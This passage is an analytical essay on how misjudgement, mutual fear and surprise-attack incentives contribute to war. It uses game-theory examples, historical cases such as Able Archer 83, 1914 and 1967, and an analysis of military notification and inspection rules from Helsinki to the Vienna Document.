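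These biases can leave each side convinced that it is the cooperative one. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis thinks Brezhnev may have been trying to meet his obligation under a recent agreement to consult about threats to peace. The Americans took his words as a threat, and after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that October they complained that Moscow had given no warning.

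Even if leaders tend to overestimate hostility, they may reasonably stay wary because they judge that an unnecessary arms race would do less harm than trusting an aggressor.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Frightened states can arm against each other for decades without fighting, so a spiral alone does not explain why one would attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of each other's fear could drive two rational players to attack even if they understood their situation. A simple game shows how it could. A and B each choose whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative figures below are A's payoffs, and B faces the same choice.

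| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −100 |
| A strikes | −20 | −60 |

Even a successful first strike leaves A worse off than peace, so A would never attack an opponent it trusted. But if B is going to strike anyway, A does better by striking too. If A puts the chance that B will strike at q, waiting is worth −100q on average, and striking is worth −20(1 − q) − 60q, or −20 − 40q. Waiting is better only when 100q is less than 20 + 40q, which means q must be below one third.

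A can reach this threshold even if it thinks B is probably peaceful. Suppose A sees a 10 per cent chance that B is determined to attack, and a 30 per cent chance that a peaceful B would attack out of fear. The total chance of attack is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, which is enough for A to strike.

A false alarm can have the same effect. Suppose A normally puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent. Its warning system detects nine out of ten real attacks, but also goes off on one in twenty occasions when no attack is coming. After an alarm, A should put the chance of attack at about 49 per cent, well above the threshold.

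A smaller first-strike advantage makes the situation safer. If both states move their missiles to submarines or strengthened silos, a victim will keep more of its forces and an attacker will face more retaliation. Suppose striking first is now worth −40 and being struck first −80, while the payoff if both strike stays at −60. Waiting is worth −80q and striking −40 − 20q, so waiting is better when q is below two thirds. The alarm in the last example would no longer lead to an attack. If moving first brought no advantage, so that any war was worth −60, A would wait unless it was certain that B would strike.

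In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used a similar calculation to judge weapons plans. He called the threshold the "critical risk". He made no separate allowance for both sides striking, so with the original figures his formula gives one fifth instead of one third. One of his examples was a proposal to station American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could easily have destroyed these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would have been much more useful in an American first strike than in retaliation. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more reason to fear an attack and would have needed less evidence of one before striking, even though more missiles might seem to strengthen deterrence. Ellsberg preferred submarines and protected or mobile missiles. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*,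 likewise argued that a force able to survive an attack does not have to be fired as soon as the warning lights flash.

The value of peace also matters, though Jervis notes that early writers on arms control largely overlooked it. If A expects its position to worsen, so that peace is worth −10 to it instead of 0, the original threshold falls from one third to one fifth.

Leaders may not weigh the odds as the model assumes. Most people prefer a guaranteed $10 to a 20 per cent chance of $55, but would rather risk a 20 per cent chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain. Jervis infers that a leader who thinks war is almost inevitable may attack for a small chance of escaping unharmed. The same psychology can also encourage restraint, because starting a nuclear war is so painful to contemplate that a leader may play down the risk that the other side is about to strike.

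### Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear forces

During the Cold War, many scholars thought neither superpower had much reason to strike first, because both had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. They later recognised that the headquarters and communications needed to use those weapons were much easier to destroy. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces and their command systems even if no leader intended it to.

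Radars, airfields and command posts often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state that attacks them to win a conventional battle may also weaken its enemy's ability to detect a nuclear strike or retaliate against one. The enemy cannot tell whether the damage is a side effect or preparation for a nuclear attack. It may disperse its nuclear weapons, give local commanders authority to fire them, or use some before it loses them. The first state may then fear a nuclear attack too.

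Posen's main examples came from NATO's plans for a war in Europe. Destroying Soviet air defences would have protected NATO's aircraft but also opened routes for nuclear bombers. In the far north, American submarines might have entered the Barents Sea to sink Soviet attack submarines before they could threaten Atlantic convoys. Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which were among the weapons most likely to survive a first strike, sheltered in the same waters.

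Posen thought political leaders could overlook these risks because they knew few details of military plans, while armed forces generally preferred to attack. Once fighting began, incomplete reports would make it hard to know what had been hit or how the enemy interpreted the attacks.

No large conventional war between major nuclear powers has tested the argument. The northern case was also not purely inadvertent, since American naval leaders in the 1980s openly discussed hunting Soviet missile submarines to pressure Moscow. Such pressure may also produce caution instead of escalation. Jervis thought the American navy's unauthorised harassment of Soviet submarines during the Cuban missile crisis probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

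### Able Archer 83

The best-known exercise that supposedly brought two sides close to nuclear war is Able Archer 83, which NATO held in November 1983. Relations between the superpowers were already very poor. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner about 350 miles off course, killing 269 people. According to the historian Taylor Downing, quoted in Live Science's *Able Archer* (2022), President Reagan could not believe that the pilot had mistaken the plane's identity, and some people in Washington demanded military retaliation. On 26 September, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders feared could destroy their command posts within minutes.

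From 1981, Soviet intelligence developed Project RYaN, a programme to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Its officers abroad had orders to report signs such as lights burning late in government buildings.

Able Archer, which ran from 7 to 11 November, was a regular command-post exercise in which headquarters staff exchanged messages about an imaginary war without moving combat troops. Miles (2021) recounts in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the scenario began with fighting in Yemen, which spread to Syria and Iran. A Soviet offensive then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and Warsaw Pact forces went on to attack West Germany and use chemical weapons. NATO staff practised requesting and authorising a limited nuclear strike, and then a further one when the first did not stop the advance.

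Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had sent its stations an urgent message wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. Soviet commanders also raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in charge of intelligence in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising American readiness. The exercise ended as planned. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that Perroots's restraint may have prevented an accidental nuclear war.

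Historians disagree about how afraid Soviet leaders were. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, describes the war scare as a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. A presidential advisory board also took the Soviet fear seriously in a 1990 review, declassified in 2015. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Project RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983, and that the Warsaw Pact's observers of the exercise were not alarmed. American intelligence agencies had similarly judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the Soviet General Staff at the time, later said he did not remember Able Archer, although NATO's larger exercises that autumn had worried him.

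There is reasonable evidence that Soviet forces took extra precautions, but much less that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Putting some aircraft on alert could have been a limited response to an exercise that the Soviets wanted to watch closely. Reports from KGB officers are also weak evidence of what the leadership believed, because the officers had orders to report warning signs, even ones they found unconvincing. Many of the Soviet records that might settle the dispute remain closed.

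The American reaction fits one of Jervis's biases, whatever Soviet leaders believed. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of attack that the United States should tell them it had no intention of attacking. He later wrote that he had been surprised to learn that Soviet officials feared the United States. Historians also disagree about how much Able Archer itself, rather than the general tension of that year, led him to this view.

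### Do spirals cause wars or reflect them?

Growing hostility between two states does not prove that fear or misunderstanding created it. Jervis gives the example of the United States and Japan, whose conflict grew throughout the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Both sides misperceived many things, but Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. The threats they exchanged mostly showed how incompatible their goals already were.

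The Seven Years' War between Britain and France is harder to classify. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that neither government wanted the war, and that their attempts to settle a minor dispute in North America made it worse. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the start. He thought the fighting began on a small scale because each side underestimated the other's willingness to fight and expected to win easily. If he is right, the cause was optimism rather than fear, and reassurance would not have prevented the war.

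A conflict can also grow without either side misunderstanding the other, because governments stake their prestige as they compete. American intelligence analysts noticed this in 1953, when they considered how to press China and the Soviet Union into an armistice in Korea. They thought the communist governments would probably agree if they faced a clear choice before any new military pressure began. Once it had begun, the analysts thought, those governments would have more prestige at stake and would find it harder to give way.

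### Does an advantage for the attacker make war more likely?

Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma becomes more dangerous when attacking is easier than defending, and Stephen Van Evera later developed this into a general explanation of war. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), Fearon compared the idea with the record of European war and found mixed support. Because it is hard to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, he looked at how wars turned out. Long wars with few decisive battles suggest that defence was stronger than attack, and short, decisive wars suggest the opposite.

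| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 | 18 |
| Median length of these wars | 4 years | Less than 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in these wars | About 152,000 | About 39,000 |

By this measure, defence was stronger in the earlier period, when armies spent much of their time besieging fortified towns. After Napoleon, larger and faster armies could win a war in a few battles. Yet great powers fought each other less than a third as often as before, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

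Fearon also found evidence for the theory. The great powers have avoided war with each other since they acquired nuclear weapons, which make conquest extremely dangerous. Distance usually helps the defender. Of the 67 wars between states after 1815, 59 involved countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, though neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

He argues that the nineteenth century was peaceful because stronger attacking forces made war riskier for the people who started it. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost his throne after a defeat. Later rulers faced armies that could reach their capitals, and subjects who expected them to justify a war. According to a study that Fearon cites, 44 per cent of governments that started and lost a war between 1815 and 1975 were violently overthrown.

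This risk can widen the bargaining range. In one of Fearon's examples, two cautious states each have an equal chance of winning everything, losing everything or ending in a stalemate that splits the territory. Each would accept any settlement that gives it at least 32 per cent of the territory. If a stalemate becomes impossible and the other two outcomes are equally likely, each would accept as little as 25 per cent.

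The evidence is limited because the later period contains only four wars between great powers, and diplomacy and domestic politics changed along with armies. Leaders may also have chosen their wars more carefully. Great powers that started wars won just over half of them before 1800, but about 74 per cent in the nineteenth century. Some of those wars may have been short because the opponent was weak, rather than because attacking had become easier in general.

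Fearon's test also measures how easily an attacker can conquer territory, whereas the surprise-attack game depends on how much a state gains by moving first. These two conditions often occur together but can affect leaders differently. Fearon suggests that, in the decades before 1914, belief in the power of attack made European leaders cautious about starting a war they might lose completely, but that once they were in a severe crisis, the supposed advantage of striking first pushed them towards war.

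## How often has misjudgement caused wars?

The claim that misjudgement causes wars can mean that leaders often choose to fight and get the consequences wrong, or that wars break out without anyone choosing them. Writers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other, but the historical record supports the first much more strongly. Many leaders have started wars and lost them, but it is hard to find a war that nobody decided to fight.

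### How often do states win the wars they start?

The political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, tried to measure misjudgement by looking at who won. They took 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and assumed that a state starts a war to win it. They counted the initiator's decision as well calculated if it won, and as a miscalculation or misperception if it lost.

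Two standard ways of identifying who started a war give different answers for 22 of the 79 wars. One is based on the first military step of any kind, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut therefore usually counted the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator. The results below average the outcomes recorded in two databases.

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or other outcome |
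|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (also counted in the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| Whole period | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The decline appears under all the definitions of "initiator" used, and it also affects strong states. Initiators with at least three times their opponent's resources won 62 per cent of their wars over the whole period, but only 42 per cent after 1945.

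However, the trend depends on which wars are in the sample. Lindley and Schildkraut cite an earlier study by Wang and Ray, which covered only wars involving great powers and found that initiators won 67 per cent of them in the twentieth century. That is a lower share than in the nineteenth century but higher than in the sixteenth, seventeenth or eighteenth.

Intervention by other countries made a large difference. In nine of the 79 wars, another country later joined the defender's side, and the initiator won only two of those nine. This fits Levy's view that misjudging foreign intervention is among the most dangerous errors. Lindley and Schildkraut suggest that leaders underrate alliances. Older research had found that allies helped each other in only about a quarter of cases, but a later study found that they did so in about three-quarters.

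The sociologist Michael Mann (2023) studied a much longer period and reached a harsher conclusion. In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, he compared several counts of how often the side that started a war won it. The counts range from 34 of 49 wars between 1816 and 1965 to 5 of 30 wars in the twentieth century, and he puts the average at about half. Much of the success in the highest count came from attacks on weak opponents. Major powers won 17 of the 18 wars they started against minor powers, but won three and lost five of those they started against other major powers.

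Mann found similar failures in earlier periods. The first emperor of China's Song dynasty tested his opponents cautiously before attacking, but his successors started six offensive wars and won one. In Latin America after independence, states that started wars won two and lost six, and all eight rulers responsible lost office. Later rulers there seem to have learned from this and fought less. Mann concludes that emotion and ideology drive rulers as much as calculation does, although he accepts that conquerors of much weaker peoples often got what they wanted.

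In *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined 88 significant uses of force between states since 1945, including interventions that governments did not call wars. He studied how leaders reached their decisions as well as how the wars ended, and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases. Leaders misjudged their opponents and often planned only for the opening stage of a conflict. In his view, they usually had information but ignored it or relied on assumptions that nobody questioned. If he is right, giving leaders more data would prevent only some of these errors.

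### Why losing a war does not prove a misjudgement

A state can judge its chances correctly and still lose a war. If every state that started a war had correctly put its chance of victory at 60 per cent, and fought because the alternative was worse, four in ten would still have lost. That is close to the share of initiators that lost outright after 1945. Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation now dominates decisions for war, but their conclusion depends on counting draws as failures too.

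One argument is that luck should help attackers as often as defenders, so it cannot explain why attackers win less often than they used to. This is a good point about the trend, but it doesn't rule out that leaders have knowingly accepted worse odds, as a declining state may do when it expects to be weaker later. Bargaining also affects the figures. Governments that expect to lose tend to make concessions, so the wars that do happen are mostly ones whose outcome is in doubt.

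Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 is the clearest challenge to the assumption that states start wars to win them. Many historians think President Anwar Sadat knew his army could not defeat Israel. He wanted a limited war that would create enough international pressure to recover the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. Israel did better in the fighting, but Egypt regained the Sinai peninsula under the peace treaty of 1979. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred to win the territory back on the battlefield. He surely would have, but if he expected to lose the war and still got what he wanted from it, he did not miscalculate.

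The test can also miss errors. It counts Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 as sound calculation, although the Japanese army had expected no better than even odds. A state may also win a war but suffer far greater losses than its leaders expected. In *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, Kapitonenko (2026) would call a decision mistaken only if the information reasonably available at the time showed that the likely losses outweighed the likely gains. By this standard, Athens and Sparta may have been reasonable to defy the much larger Persian Empire in the fifth century BCE even if they had lost. This standard is better than judging by defeat, but it requires historians to reconstruct what leaders knew, and Lindley and Schildkraut note that scholars have no agreed rules for doing so.

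### Has any war begun by accident?

In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) argues that the historical record contains no accidental wars, in which a crisis spirals into war without anyone deciding to fight. The usual example is the First World War, but he says modern research traces it to deliberate choices. He argues that the absence of accidental wars is a problem for theories of deterrence, bargaining and spirals that assume they can happen.

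Geoffrey Blainey had reached the same conclusion decades earlier. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, quote his statement that "no wars are unintended or 'accidental'". He added that a war's length, its bloodiness and the loser's defeat are often unintended. In one of the few modern cases that come close to an accidental war, Japanese officers seized the Chinese city of Mukden in September 1931, and then the rest of Manchuria, without permission from the government in Tokyo. Blainey still would not call this an accident, because the officers knew what they were doing.

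Military mishaps have often caused crises without causing wars. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but Pottinger and Turpin see no serious chance that either would have led to war. They think a government that goes to war after a mishap is using it as a pretext.

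Political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg is more cautious in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024). He argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and stresses that leaders often look for ways to avoid escalation. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran fired many drones and missiles at Israel. Neither attack started a full-scale war. When Israel and Iran did go to war in June 2025, Israel started it with a planned attack.

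These cases show that incidents rarely lead to war unless a government decides to fight, but that decision may still be poorly informed. Blainey himself held both views, and a review published by the Hoover Institution quotes his remark that in one sense "every war comes from a misunderstanding". A war that one government chooses deliberately may also depend on another's misjudgement. China chose to fight in Korea in 1950, but a clearer warning might have led American leaders to stop their advance.

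Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Scheideler (2013), in *Inadvertent War*, uses that term for wars that follow a crisis although neither side wanted to fight, and considers them rare but real. Kapitonenko similarly defines accidental wars as those that begin without a clear intention to fight at the outset. If a government enters a crisis hoping for a concession, raises the stakes and finally orders an attack, Quackenbush would count that order as a decision for war, while Kapitonenko could still call the war accidental.

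The historical record is least informative about nuclear accidents. After two aircraft collide, leaders have time to decide what to do, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile launched because of a fault. In *Accidental War*, an essay from the early nuclear age, Goldstein and Miller argued that no precautions could rule out every failure when a state keeps many weapons constantly ready to fire.

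The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far is only weak evidence of safety. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of such a war had been 1 per cent every year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 46 per cent. This calculation does not show that the risk was ever that high. False alarms that ended harmlessly, such as the Soviet one in September 1983, are evidence that warning systems fail and that people can catch the failure in time.

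### The July crisis of 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary, with German support, declared war on Serbia a month later, and Russia prepared to defend Serbia. By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

The case that the First World War was an accident rests mainly on military timetables. Germany planned to defeat France quickly and then turn against Russia, whose army took longer to assemble. Every day of Russian preparation made the German plan less likely to work. Russia began preparing on 24 and 25 July 1914, and German intelligence noticed. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's position was getting worse every day. The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that the leaders tried to back away but that military schedules dragged them forward.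 Winston Churchill, quoted in *The elusive explanation* (2009), wrote that studying the war's causes left a sense of "the defective control of individuals upon world fortunes".

There is good evidence against this account. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that governments understood the danger of mobilising. Russia tried to keep its early measures secret, which would have made little sense if it had thought them harmless. Political leaders could also overrule military convenience. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that an accidental clash would not make France look like the aggressor. On 6 August, after war had begun, Poincaré worried that Germany might accept an American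 offer to mediate, because he expected France and its allies to win.

German leaders also had a reason to choose war. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. The army had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

Scholars who reject the idea that the war of 1914 was an accident still disagree about how much misjudgement mattered. The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local war against Serbia, because it might be the last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. If so, Germany would have gone to war even if it had judged Russia's resolve correctly. Trachtenberg thinks German leaders backed Austria for so long because they believed Russia was bluffing. Bethmann learned on 29 July that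 Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer, the best-known critic of German policy in 1914, answer that Berlin mainly wanted Russia to take the blame for the war.

Bethmann's message is better evidence for Trachtenberg's view than for Copeland's, since a chancellor set on a continental war would have had little reason to press his ally so hard. But by then he had been accepting a serious risk of war for weeks.

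Beliefs about how the war would go are also harder to establish than the familiar story of a "short-war illusion" suggests. Pottinger and Turpin cite German officers who expected to beat France in four to six weeks, and British ministers who expected Germany to lose within months. The Sydney Institute describes Blainey's view that the leaders thought they were playing chess when they were throwing dice. But the historian Stig Förster, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, found that German military leaders understood what such a war would be like and accepted it anyway. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings while privately making sure the foreign minister knew how weak the army was. Confident statements from 1914 may therefore reflect what officials felt they had to say more than what they believed.

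### The Six-Day War of 1967

In May 1967 the Soviet Union gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his army into the Sinai, demanded that United Nations peacekeepers leave, and announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said for ten years that it would treat such a closure as a cause for war. It attacked on 5 June and within hours destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

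The 1967 crisis looks inadvertent if Nasser wanted a political success and went further than he had planned. Part of his army was fighting in Yemen, which made it a bad time to start a war with Israel. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the crisis, said in 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war, because the two divisions first sent into the Sinai were too few for an offensive. Both air forces were vulnerable on their airfields, which made waiting dangerous for Israel even if an Egyptian attack was unlikely.

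The evidence for deliberate choice is stronger. Nasser knew what Israel had said about the straits. According to Sadat's memoirs, Nasser told his colleagues that closing the straits would make war certain, and his military commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, assured him that the army was ready. Sadat wrote this years later and had reasons to make Amer look responsible, but Nasser had also spoken publicly about the possibility of war. Israeli ministers debated for about two weeks before approving the attack. Menachem Begin, one of those ministers, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

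Neither government stumbled into the war without knowing the danger. Egypt's worst error was to overrate its own army.

### Comparing wars with crises that ended peacefully

Historians who look for misperceptions before a war will almost always find some, because governments misjudge each other all the time. During the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island and did not know that warheads for short-range nuclear weapons had arrived. If the crisis had ended in war, historians would now list these errors among the war's causes.

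To find out whether misperception makes war more likely, researchers would have to compare wars with crises that ended peacefully. If, for example, 20 out of 100 crises led to war, and leaders seriously misjudged their opponents in 18 of those 20, researchers would still need to know how often leaders did so in the other 80.

| | Misperception in 72 of the 80 peaceful crises | Misperception in 40 of the 80 peaceful crises |
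|---|---|---|
| Crises with misperception that led to war | 18 of 90 (20%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |
| Crises without misperception that led to war | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 42 (5%) |

In the middle column, misperception makes no difference to the risk of war, although it came before nine wars out of ten. In the right column, war is about six times as likely when leaders misjudge each other. Lindley and Schildkraut, Mann and Lebow all count wars or uses of force, so we can't tell from their figures which column is closer to the truth. Lebow acknowledges that miscalculation can also keep the peace, but does not study those cases.

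Even a proper comparison could overstate how often misjudgement causes war. Intense disputes may make leaders more likely both to fight and to misread each other, so misjudgement and war could occur together without one causing the other. Researchers also know how each crisis ended, and may search harder for errors when it ended in war.

A related problem with the theory of bargaining under uncertainty is that researchers who know no more than the leaders did cannot use uncertainty to predict which crises will end in war, although it can explain why there was a risk of one. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that uncertainty must be compatible with both war and peace, because leaders who could tell which was coming would no longer be uncertain. A state that demands a large concession takes the same gamble, on the same information, whether its opponent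 gives way or goes to war.

The best available test of whether misjudgement caused a particular war is to ask what would have happened if the leaders had held accurate beliefs. The answer depends on which belief is corrected. If Germany had known early in July 1914 that Russia would fight, it might have restrained Austria, unless Copeland is right about German aims. Something close to this test took place in 1967, when Nasser's chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, went to Syria soon after the Soviet warning and found no sign of the reported Israeli troops. Nasser continued the build-up anyway. A more accurate view of Egypt's own army might have stopped him, but he would have had to get it from his commanders, who were telling him the army was ready.

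## How do transparency and notification reduce misjudgement?

In 1967 Egypt's chief of staff could check the Soviet report about Israeli troops because Syria, an ally, let him look. A government that suspects an adversary usually has to rely on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and rumour, which may show that an army is moving but seldom why. Under notification and inspection rules, the government moving the army explains why, and other states get a limited right to check. Fisher quotes an early statement that the aim was to provide "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats".

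A state planning an attack can also announce an exercise, so notice alone does not prove peaceful intent. In Fearon's bargaining game, costless statements changed nothing because opponents had the same reason to make them whether or not they were willing to fight. Advance notice is more useful than such statements only if peaceful states give it more readily than aggressors do.

### What an announcement tells a neighbour

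Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, in any given month, that its neighbour is preparing to attack. Suppose also that large troop movements occur in 90 per cent of the months in which the neighbour is preparing an attack and in 20 per cent of peaceful months, mostly for training. With these illustrative figures, seeing a large movement raises the government's estimate from 5 to about 19 per cent.

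Now suppose that states agree to announce large movements in advance. In every 100 months, peaceful states make large movements in 20 and announce them in 18, since they nearly always comply. Attackers make large movements in 90 and announce them in 30 to disguise their intent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 months.

| What the government sees | Peaceful months | Months of attack preparation | Chance of attack |
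|---|---|---|---|
| No large movement | 760 | 5 | Under 1% |
| A large movement, with no notification rule | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| An announced movement | 171 | 15 | 8% |
| An unannounced movement | 19 | 30 | 61% |

A notification rule makes most troop movements less worrying and a few much more worrying, though it does not make them less worrying on average. A government observing them can then concentrate on those few.

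The same rule makes an honest failure to notify dangerous. If a peaceful army's staff forget to send the notice, or send it to the wrong office, the neighbour's estimate of the chance of attack rises to 61 per cent instead of 19, well above the one third at which fear alone led a state to strike first in the surprise-attack game. Careless compliance also weakens the warning. If peaceful states announced only half of their movements, an unannounced one would imply a 24 per cent chance of attack and an announced one 14 per cent, so the government would learn much less from whether a movement was announced.

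If attackers announced 90 per cent of their troop movements, as peaceful states do, notice would not help distinguish between them, and the estimated chance of attack would stay at 19 per cent. Inspection matters because it makes a false notice riskier. An attacker that announces an exercise tells other states where and when to look, and foreign officers may arrive to compare the troops on the ground with the notice. If that risk led attackers to announce only 6 per cent of their movements, the estimated chance of attack would be below 2 per cent after an announced movement and about 69 per cent after an unannounced one.

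An attacker can also disguise its preparations as routine exercises. If large movements took place in 60 per cent of peaceful months, seeing one would raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 5 to about 7 per cent. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973, and Israeli intelligence believed the preparations for the October attack were another exercise. Limiting the number and size of exercises can therefore make a warning clearer without weakening the army.

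### From Helsinki to Vienna

The European rules began with weak commitments that nobody could check. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, the participating states agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, stating their purpose, area, dates and size. But notification was on "a voluntary basis", and states could announce a hastily arranged manoeuvre at the earliest opportunity. Each host decided whether to invite observers and how many. For the Soviet Union, the measure covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. A peaceful government could use these rules to reassure others, but a false notice carried little risk, and a missing one was weak evidence of bad intentions.

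The next round of talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Able Archer. For a year and a half, the Soviet Union and its allies favoured general declarations, while NATO wanted specific measures. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, a substantial agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated it would accept inspection on its territory. The delegates' mandate required them to finish by 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the text three days later.

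The Stockholm rules covered all of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals. States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if the forces formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments. Amphibious landings and parachute drops had a lower threshold of 3,000 troops, presumably because such forces are especially useful for a surprise attack. The host had to invite observers from every participating state if an exercise involved at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or drop.

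The host arranged what observers saw, giving them a map, daily briefings and a guided visit to some of the units. Inspectors had more freedom, because the state that sent them chose the area. A government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the receiving state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both, and their government sent its report to all the other participants. The receiving state could dispute the reasons for the request, but could not delay the visit on those grounds. It could refuse only if it had already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the same country.

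The Stockholm Document also required states to exchange, by 15 November each year, a calendar of the following year's notifiable exercises. They could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one with more than 75,000 unless they had also forecast it a year before the calendar was due. An attacker that wanted to disguise a very large force as an exercise would have had to plan this long before a crisis arose.

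The OSCE's Vienna Document, which states first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, lowered the thresholds again.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which states give notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Period of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | If the host wishes | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
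| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state | Up to three a year, plus visits to check data |

Writers sometimes confuse the Vienna Document's thresholds for notification and observation. The threshold for observers is 13,000 troops, but War on the Rocks, a defence website, gave that figure for notification in an article on Russian exercises.

Under the Vienna Document, states also exchange annual data on the organisation, personnel, major weapons and peacetime locations of their forces, and on their military budgets. These figures help other states interpret what they see later. For example, an inspector who finds three hundred tanks at a base can't judge whether that is unusual without knowing how many are normally there. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that such measures are partly meant to detect behaviour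 that does not match what a state has declared. A state worried by another's unusual military activity can request an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

States check the data through evaluation visits to individual units. Each country must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits. The quota for area inspections is the same for every country, so Russia need accept no more of them than Malta. Once other states have used up a country's quota, nobody can demand another inspection there that year, even in a crisis.

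Hamilton (2021), in *U.S. hosts Russia for a Vienna Document 2011 specified area inspection*, records that Russian officers spent two days at the American army's garrison in Bavaria, Germany, in December 2021. The Americans showed them the ranges at Grafenwöhr and, according to DVIDS, an American military media service, flew them over two training areas and a barracks. An inspection like this could show Russia that no attack force was assembling there and that these bases posed no immediate threat, but Russia still invaded Ukraine two months later.

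### Exercises without warning

The Stockholm and Vienna rules both exempt exercises that commanders call without warning the troops from the 42-day advance notice, because an army can't test how fast its units leave barracks if it announces the test ahead of time. The government instead gives notice when the troops start, and need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

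The exemption is reasonable for an occasional test of readiness, but it covers the movements that most resemble an attack. If a state uses it often, its neighbours grow used to large movements without warning and learn less from the next one, just as they would if the state forgot to send notices.

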